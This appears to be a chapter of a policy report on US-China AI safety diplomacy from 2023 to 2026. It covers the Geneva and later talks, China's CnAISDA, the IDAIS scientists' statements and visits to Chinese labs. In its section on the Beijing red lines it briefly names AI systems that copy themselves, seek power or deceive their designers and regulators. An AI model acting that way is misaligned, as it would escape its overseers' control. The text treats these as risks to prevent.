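The official talks that Biden and Xi had endorsed took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and lasted a day. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry. They issued no joint statement and announced no date for another round. The American side said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, and repeated its view that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments held no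 second round before Biden left office.

The Geneva talks produced no commitments, as critics say, but it is hard to see how they raised China's standing, since the meeting was closed, the officials were little known and each side came out complaining about the other. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, as *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Volny, reports. That commitment was much more definite than the Bletchley Declaration. The Geneva talks may have helped prepare it, but the two leaders' staffs also had other channels.

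### A network without China

A week after Geneva, governments met again in Seoul, and several committed to linking their safety institutes in a network. Chinese representatives attended, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the summit's voluntary commitments for AI developers, but China was not among the governments that promised to build the network. When the US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, the founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, one of the two leading countries in the field, was not a member, although the Bletchley summit had called for an "internationally inclusive network" a year earlier.

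China's absence from the membership list may not mean that anyone excluded it. DigiChina reports that observers privately offered several explanations: the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, Chinese officials may have been too slow to set up an institute, or Beijing may have held back because it feared announcing one and then being turned away. Singer and colleagues describe several Chinese groups that seemed to be competing during those months to become the national institute, with new bodies appearing in both Beijing and Shanghai. So even if the organisers wanted to include China, they had no obvious institution to invite.

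The organisers admitted individual Chinese experts to some of the San Francisco meetings. This is a sensible compromise if the main worry is legitimation, because the network could hear what the experts knew without giving the Chinese state a nameplate or signature to display. But a professor attending alone cannot promise that any Chinese laboratory will run a test or share its results.

### What CnAISDA is

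CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its website gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies around the world. DigiChina found that the site was only in English and that many of its links did not work.

CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
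- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutes;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential state-linked think tank;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a ministry research body.

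Singer and colleagues were surprised to find CCID in the group because it has little to do with AI specifically. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent economic development among members otherwise interested in safety.

Some CnAISDA members, including the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy and CAICT, already test models, for example to see whether they would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA itself does no testing. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

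Several of the people behind CnAISDA have strong views on the dangers of AI and close ties to China's leadership. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. He told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is not listed on CnAISDA's website but announced the organisation in Paris and in a newspaper article.

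Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not establish which part of the government provided the support. They think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. DigiChina saw no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, though the state supervises every member and some are under ministries.

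CnAISDA also presented an initiative in Paris, with six proposals. One is for scientists and governments to agree on "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This went further than some democracies had gone. France and India had launched their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might escape human control. But the initiative also makes the United Nations the "central platform" for consultation, which is Beijing's usual preference, and endorses "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. A foreign institute that signed the initiative because of the thresholds would also have endorsed these positions.

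Fu also took a position on a commercial question in her article. She argued that open-source models, which anyone can download and in which Chinese developers are strong, have safety advantages over the closed models of leading Western companies. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Fu was openly trying to influence readers, who could weigh her argument knowing which government she had served.

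### What Beijing's backing implies

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Singer and colleagues judge that the Chinese government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. If they are right, the critics have a stronger case, because Beijing would have little reason to make significant concessions once other governments had let it into their meetings. CnAISDA can represent China abroad without placing any new demands on Chinese developers, which fits this reading.

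The finding is an inference, however, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge. They base it on CnAISDA's design, the leadership's focus on economic growth, interviews and Chinese documents, but do not cite an official stating the motive. Some of what they report suggests a more serious interest in safety. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had also drawn up a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Those pledges are voluntary too, but they apply to the companies that build the models.

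Wanting recognition also does not mean receiving it. CnAISDA appeared in Paris just as the Americans were losing interest in AI safety. JD Vance, the vice-president, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign a summit statement that China signed. The founding director of the American safety institute resigned, and the Commerce Department later renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to struggle to find partners for sensitive work such as joint testing, although the British institute had previously approached Chinese organisations and Singapore had tested models with the Beijing academy. They report no case of a third government citing contact with CnAISDA as a reason to support a Chinese position. Such a case would be evidence of harm from legitimation.

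If Beijing mainly wants to take part, other governments also have something to bargain with. Members of the institutes' network could, for example, have offered admission in return for published tests of the most capable Chinese models, which would have made the seat much harder to describe as a gift.

CnAISDA probably did more for its founders' standing at home than for China's standing abroad. Singer and colleagues expect it to have an effect mainly through its member institutions and experts, who gained political capital from the successful launch. These members argue inside China for rules on the most dangerous models. Critics might answer that the Party can use such experts abroad and ignore them at home. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that these members are a minority in Chinese AI policy and that nobody yet knows whether they can turn their new standing into rules.

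### Does leaving China out produce rivals?

The sequence of events only partly supports a common argument for inviting China, that shutting it out drives it to build competing bodies. Beijing already had an invitation to Bletchley when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so the invitation did not stop it from promoting its own design. In July 2025 it went further and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The proposal came after the institutes' network had formed without China, but it also fits an ambition to lead in AI that DigiChina traces to a 2017 State Council plan.

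CnAISDA is a poor example of a rival. It copied the foreign institutes and asked to work with them, and its founding text gives those institutes an active role alongside the United Nations, the forum Beijing normally prefers. It also began too early to be a reaction to the San Francisco meeting. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the UN describing a body roughly like a safety institute. Singer and colleagues say the founders were motivated by the chance to join the international conversation.

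This suggests a somewhat different argument from the one defenders usually make. The prospect of a seat gave Chinese experts a reason to build an institute that foreigners could talk to, and an argument to use with their own government. A refusal might have taken both away. An unconditional invitation might have done the same, since nobody needs to set up an institute to attend a meeting where they already have a place. This is only one case, and the founders might have succeeded without encouragement from abroad.

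### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument holds even if China breaks its promises, but it applies equally to the Chinese side, which will hope to learn the same things about American companies.

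He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the first round in the United States in September. It was part of the two countries' eighth round of trade consultations, according to a commerce ministry spokesman quoted in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The negotiators also dealt with tariff cuts and plans for trade and investment councils. Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but this time the foreign ministry seemed to have little to do with the talks. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

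The advantage of including AI safety in the trade talks is that a vice premier can settle matters that a foreign ministry department head cannot. The risk is that either government may suspend the safety channel too during a dispute over tariffs.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts that followed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November". Both mentioned a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence"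 instead. The State Council kept "AI" in its English text, as did *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

The difference over the name matters little for safety, but it is a small test of influence, and neither government persuaded the other to use its term in public. They also found little common ground. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments needed to make a habit of talking before a crisis came.

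Bessent set out US aims in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also co-hosts the Track II talks on the digital economy. According to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Britain had kept this subject for the second day at Bletchley, after China had left the talks. Three years later, the United States proposed to discuss it with China directly. In a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) similarly suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

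The alert channel was less developed than the announcements implied. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a definition of a serious incident, each side can decide that its own accidents do not qualify.

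### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. But no written statement after the meeting mentioned the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Volny adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that the American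 side had not explained what counts as involving a human. An officer might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

If the Chinese version is accurate, Xi conceded nothing new, because the ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021 already called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Critics can point to this as a good example of status without commitments, since Beijing earned credit in Washington for repeating a five-year-old slogan. But the United States made no greater commitment in writing. Trump reportedly said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulation, but he also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A Chinese official who suspected that Washington wanted to look responsible without accepting constraints would also have evidence.

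The talks did not soften American policy either. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Even if the dialogue gave Beijing some standing, Bessent, who led it for the United States, still criticised Chinese AI. In the same interview in which he praised the agreement, he said that the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

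It is not clear whether the round due by the end of November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that officials were settling the agenda and participants through the trade channel. There has since been no confirmation that the delegations met that day, and no announcement of a postponement. Meetings between the two armed forces are better documented. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two that month, a crisis communications group in Washington on 2 and 3 November and a maritime safety group in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. It also reported that Trump and Xi were to meet within days for the fourth time that year.

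## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their joint statements

The US and Chinese governments have put little in writing about AI safety, while scientists who speak only for themselves have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists, began in October 2023, and each of its five rounds has ended with a joint statement. The statements help in judging whether such meetings serve the Chinese state, because anyone can compare them with the Chinese government's positions and check who used them afterwards.

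### Organisers, partners and signatories

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the American non-profit FAR.AI, the forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024.

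The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. That removes one conflict of interest, since employees of Anthropic and of the Chinese company Zhipu AI have signed its statements. But it is still unclear who does fund the forum, and whether the Chinese co-hosts covered part of the cost in Beijing and Shanghai. None of the announced partners is a united front body. The Chinese partners are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The United States put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist a year after the Beijing meeting. All three institutes now belong to CnAISDA.

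The Chinese share of the signatories has grown. Only four of the 19 people who signed in 2023 worked for institutions in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for Shanghai, about half of them from Chinese organisations. They include Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, two staff members of the state-linked think tank CAICT, and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. The CAICT signatures make it harder to present the statement as the private opinion of scientists. But CAICT tests models and helps write Chinese standards, so its staff can do more than a professor can to put the statement into practice.

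| Meeting | Partners | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models, independent audits of developers, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Five red lines, registration of large training runs, an international audit of national rules |
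| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that an international body can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

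### What the statements ask of Beijing

The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements name no country. They address "governments" or "states" or, at their most specific, in the Oxford statement, the "leading AI nations". The statements do not mention China's surveillance of its citizens or American controls on chips. A critic can fairly say that Chinese signatories risked little by asking governments in general to behave better.

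Some of the requests would still require substantial concessions from Beijing if governments adopted them. In the Beijing statement, published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that a country's access to world markets should depend on an international audit of whether its rules met global standards. China would have to let outsiders assess its regulation, which its diplomats would probably resist because they put great weight on sovereignty. American officials might resist just as hard. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Because the Chinese state funds the academy that co-hosted the meeting, this is the closest the statement comes to a measurable demand on Beijing.

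The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies and anything built from them, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). That rule would fall heavily on Chinese companies, which give away many of their best models. Yao and Zhang signed the statement, but Fu Ying later argued the opposite, in favor of open-source models, in the article that announced CnAISDA.

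IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls for research into ways for states to check one another's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs, without exposing secrets. It also calls on states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over AI's capabilities. The statement accepts that this competition will continue and does not call on Washington to relax its export controls, though a suspicious reader might take the proposal as a request that the West lower its guard.

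The three texts also leave out the Chinese government's favourite phrases. Unlike CnAISDA's founding initiative, none mentions the United Nations, nor does any mention sovereignty or technological monopolies. The closest echoes of Chinese diplomacy are a reference to "capacity building" in the Oxford text and the wish in the Beijing text that countries share the benefits of AI broadly, which many Western scientists also want. If Chinese officials tried to write their positions into these statements, they had little success.

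### Where the Beijing red lines went

The five red lines of March 2024 are precise enough to look for in later documents. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, act to unduly increase its own power, autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe, rather than regulators having to show that they were dangerous.

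On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers have an interest in reporting this, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

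The *Financial Times* reported the red lines within days. Digital Watch's summary of that report, *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks*, repeated the scientists' comparison with Cold War efforts to avert nuclear war. Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, on the "remarkable agreement" he found there. This coverage credited the scientists rather than the Chinese government, but a casual reader could mistake agreement among two dozen people who had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks for agreement between countries.

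Chinese officials continued to use their own terms. Four months later the World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), whose opening paragraphs call for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" and for global cooperation. That September Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had relied on IDAIS statements to draw up policies and regulations. His remark appears in the organisers' own announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), where he gave no example. He may know of one, but outsiders cannot check.

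Better evidence comes from the laboratories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from AI. Its red lines and early-warning indicators cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, uncontrolled AI research, deception and self-replication, which make up most of the Beijing list. According to Concordia AI, an accompanying report tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing the red lines. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, so they knew the Beijing red lines, but they could also have borrowed from Western companies, several of which had published similar thresholds by then. Either way, people who build models in China were now testing for these dangers.

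By 2026 China's leaders were talking about loss of control themselves. In July Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that AI needed stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. He added that the UN should have the main role in governing it. Guo was answering a question about warnings from American researchers, so IDAIS may not have influenced his wording. If IDAIS did contribute, Beijing accepted the scientists' description of the danger but proposed its own remedy.

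The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in a memo as evidence of a "desire to coordinate". The memo lends more standing to Chinese official positions than anything in the IDAIS texts, because a Western group is vouching for the government's intentions. Readers can check that Xi said the words quoted, but MIRI badly wants an agreement and chose the quotations to show that one is possible.

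### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting is the best example for those who worry about legitimation. It took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The state-backed World AI Conference opened there the next day, and many of the same people took part in both. Geoffrey Hinton, a Canada-based Nobel laureate who signed the scientists' statement, and Bengio gave keynote speeches at the conference. Russell, Yao and Gillian Hadfield, another regular IDAIS participant, sat on a panel there with Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory had co-hosted the dialogue.

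Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. He later met a vice minister of science and technology. In public he spoke mostly about losing control of AI, and Concordia AI thinks he probably did so in private too. The official accounts of the two meetings show Hinton and his hosts agreeing, but not which specific dangers anyone raised, how AI might escape control or how worried Hinton was. In the first account, Chen promises to coordinate "development with safety" and the foreign guests agree that progress must go with safety. The second quotes Hinton as saying that AI "must remain under human control", but the premier said much the same when he opened the conference.

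The conference itself announced two large projects. The first was a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a system for exchanging information about threats, and more research on how models work internally. The organisers issued it under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and named no body to carry it out. The second was the global AI cooperation organisation proposed by Premier Li Qiang, with tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Officials said it would aim to increase cooperation on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance better.

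Some Chinese outlets conflated the scientists' statement with the official programme. Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, a report for the Shanghai financial news service Yicai, said the "Shanghai Consensus" was written during the conference and called it the "first global call" to keep AI under human control. Both details are wrong, since the dialogue closed the day before the conference opened and the Oxford signatories had called for human control in 2023. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) gave the order of events correctly but said Hinton's calls "align with" the government's initiatives. The name added to the confusion because the government's own text from the previous year was the Shanghai Declaration.

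This mattered because the scientists wanted mandatory testing and an international body that could verify whether anyone had crossed a red line, whereas the Action Plan also covers testing but is not binding. Someone who took the statement for part of the plan would credit Beijing with commitments it had not made.

The choice of date helped the organisers, whose participants presented the statement to senior officials and technology executives in Shanghai that week. The conference also held its first plenary session on AI safety, hosted by CnAISDA, where the head of CAICT warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Holding the dialogue in another month would have kept it further from the state's publicity, and probably from its decision-makers too. The date may also have protected the Chinese signatories, because a meeting beside an event that the premier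 opens is safer for them than one abroad.

The Chinese press reports and the official accounts of Hinton's meetings are evidence that people in China used the scientists' presence to make the programme look good. They do not show that any government supported Beijing's plan because Hinton appeared to support it. China Daily argued for China's approach that July by attacking American chip controls and the European Union's strict regulation, and that argument does not depend on support from foreign scientists.

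### The cooperation organisation in 2026

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July. This time Xi gave the opening speech, to an audience that included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. During the conference, governments signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Semafor, an American news site, counted 29 countries in the group, which does not include the United States.

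WAICO's declared purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI. The official description, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), lists sovereignty, equality and the "diversity of civilizations" among its principles. It does not mention testing models or verifying claims, which were the scientists' reasons for wanting an international body. The founding governments might add such work later, but so far Beijing has built an institution for the part of its 2025 programme that wins support in poorer countries.

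The Action Plan has had mixed results. It called for a global dialogue on AI governance, and the UN held one in Geneva in July 2026, though China supported this UN project and did not run it. The chair's statement of 2026 repeats the plan's call for risk warning and emergency response. It omits the shared platforms for safety tests, the proposal of most practical use to foreign safety institutes, and mentions only countries recognising one another's standards. It adds a passage on attacks against finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on leading companies to build guardrails into their models.

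The scientists had reached a similar conclusion in April at their fifth meeting, in London, which dealt with attacks that use AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that people with few technical skills would probably have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, with biological misuse soon after. The similarity to the conference's text is probably not due to IDAIS, since American AI models had alarmed governments around the world that spring with their ability to break into computers.

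Semafor's report on Geneva shows how Beijing attracted WAICO's members. Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere that free Chinese models could help their economies. A US State Department spokesperson responded that such partnerships leave countries dependent on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. Officials from several countries had their own doubts, mostly about undisclosed training data and political slant. They were weighing price, reliability and dependence on a great power. Nobody has identified a member government that joined because Western scientists had been in Shanghai, and given what China was offering, it is hard to believe that their presence mattered much.

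### Two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word for "safety" in all these texts is *anquan* (安全), which also means "security". In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signatories wanted auditors to examine developers' "information security and model safety", but the Chinese version uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety". Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, as printed in People's Daily (2026), also uses the word in two senses. He asked how people could guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, and soon afterwards described AI as a source of common *anquan*, the standard Chinese diplomatic phrase for security among states.

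A Chinese official who promises "AI *anquan*" could therefore mean that a model will not help make a pathogen, that hackers cannot steal its data, or that it will not contradict the Party about Taiwan. The English word a translator chooses can hide the difference. For example, the English version of the 2026 chair's statement uses the term "security risks" in its passage on keeping AI under human control.

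Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Western researchers had been too quick to see agreement. He pointed to standards released that March by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that companies must satisfy before they can legally launch a model in the country. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

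Colville then tested three chatbots from companies that had signed the Chinese version of the Seoul commitments or helped to draft the standards. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The answers from Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's models contained praise for the government's work instead of any programmes. The answer from Alibaba's model contained both. Zhipu's model answered a test question on Taiwan's move to democracy with a denial that any such process existed.

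The main part of Colville's argument is sound, because the standards are public rules with legal consequences. Three chatbots are a small sample, though, and others dispute how far such censorship reaches abroad. Semafor cites the China analyst Samm Sacks, who argues that Chinese open-source models do not "uniformly censor information" and that users can alter them. Colville concluded, less convincingly, that "safety" in those commitments mainly meant political security, because ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards. But the signatories also promised to have safety teams, test their models and protect their infrastructure, and companies can sincerely make such promises while obeying the censors.

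The main reply to Colville is that extreme risks are a different subject, on which the two countries have the mutual interest that Edelman described. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, was less reliable than American ones at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. They add that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would hurt the whole world economy, as the Covid pandemic did. These risks exist whatever Chinese chatbots may say about Taiwan. Colville himself accepts that scientists on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks, and his narrower objection is to treating a shared word as proof of a shared aim.

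### How well the wording separates them

The Oxford statement does this badly. Its signatories wanted advanced systems to follow their designers' intent and "appropriate norms and values", without saying whose. The Chinese text says "social norms and values" (社会规范与价值观), and the regulator could reply that its tests for core socialist values already cover this. The signatories also listed "compelling misinformation" among the dangers and warned that even well-behaved AI might destabilise "existing institutions", which became "existing social mechanisms" in Chinese. A Party official worried about social stability could endorse these passages without changing any rules.

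Beijing could also use the request that governments register powerful models to claim that it is ahead of the West, because China already makes companies file theirs. But the signatories wanted governments to know about dangerous models from the time companies create them. The Chinese filing system applies when a company offers a model to the public, and its top priority is politics.

The Beijing red lines are much more specific. They cover AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people in charge, and a censor could not use any of them to ban an essay on Taiwan. The Venice signatories tied their safety requirements to the same red lines, so "safety" has a definite meaning there, and the London statement deals with attacks that any government would call a threat. The slogans are looser. In Chinese, "AI safety is a global public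 good" uses the word *anquan*, which also means security, and an official can quote that line without the pages that explain it. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua scholar who wants scientists to work together on tests that anyone can check, concedes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that politics still affects where people draw red lines.

None of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements specifies that political content is outside its scope. An explicit exclusion would have made the statements harder to misuse, but the Chinese participants might have been unable to sign them. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, and the following year his company's chatbot denied that Taiwan had become a democracy through any process. He had not broken a promise, because the red lines do not cover what models tell people about politics. For the same reason, the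 Westerners who signed with him had not endorsed the censorship.

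## Two visits in 2026: Western analysts in Chinese labs, Concordia AI at OpenAI

The IDAIS meetings ended in published statements, but most visits produce no joint text, so outsiders depend on what the visitors and their hosts choose to tell them. In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British writers toured China's leading AI companies, and many published long accounts. In October, staff from Concordia AI, the Beijing safety group, briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, but the public knows much less about what they said.

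### Nine days in the companies

The tour ran from 26 April to 4 May and covered Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The travellers mainly wanted to know how Chinese companies build their models. Some also asked about safety, but the tour was not a safety dialogue. The group met staff of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba, Xiaomi, MiniMax and several other companies. One traveller, Kevin Xu, estimated in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that he had met researchers from roughly 85% of the leading laboratories.

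Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI* (2026) credits the idea for the trip to one of the visitors, the writer Jasmine Sun, and says that a group called SAIL organised it. Because a visitor proposed it, the tour differs from the sponsored visits that Mattis warns about, but it is unclear who paid for the flights and hotels, and some of the companies gave their guests branded gifts.

The companies had their own reasons for hosting the visit. The Beijing News, a newspaper run by the city's Party authorities, suggested that the trip had proved to international experts that China was capable of breakthroughs. One of those experts was Alex Colville, who had tested Chinese chatbots for the China Media Project the year before. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, he quotes the newspaper's anonymous source, whom the group had met on the trip. The source said that, the top American companies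 aside, "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these visiting scholars". The source also called the exchange "a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese AI large-scale models overseas", and hoped that companies like Apple and Walmart would adopt the models.

Colville concluded that he and the others "had a role to play in the international marketing plans of these companies". The hosts wanted respected American experts to form a good impression and pass it on to readers in business and technology. This is legitimation, but the person quoted wanted customers and did not mention any Party aim. The newspaper presented the visit as foreigners seeing proof of Chinese innovation, which is closer to what the critics fear.

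### What the guests wrote afterwards

The hosts made a good impression. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, described the "genuine warmth" of the people he met and said that the "cut-throat" talk of geopolitics in the United States had not affected them. Matt White, a Linux Foundation executive who travelled with Lambert for part of the route, wrote in *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) that the researchers "are not policy instruments". He bases this on eight days of meetings and several years of earlier contact, which makes him a better judge of these people but also gives him more to lose by offending them.

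However, the travellers drew different conclusions about American controls on advanced chips, the policy that Beijing would most like to see relaxed. In Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, one participant concluded that shortages of computing power were holding back Chinese AI, which suggests that the controls work. Another, whose article Xu lists with the rest, argued that the controls had created America's toughest competition. If the hosts were trying to persuade their guests of one view about chips, they did not succeed with at least one of these two.

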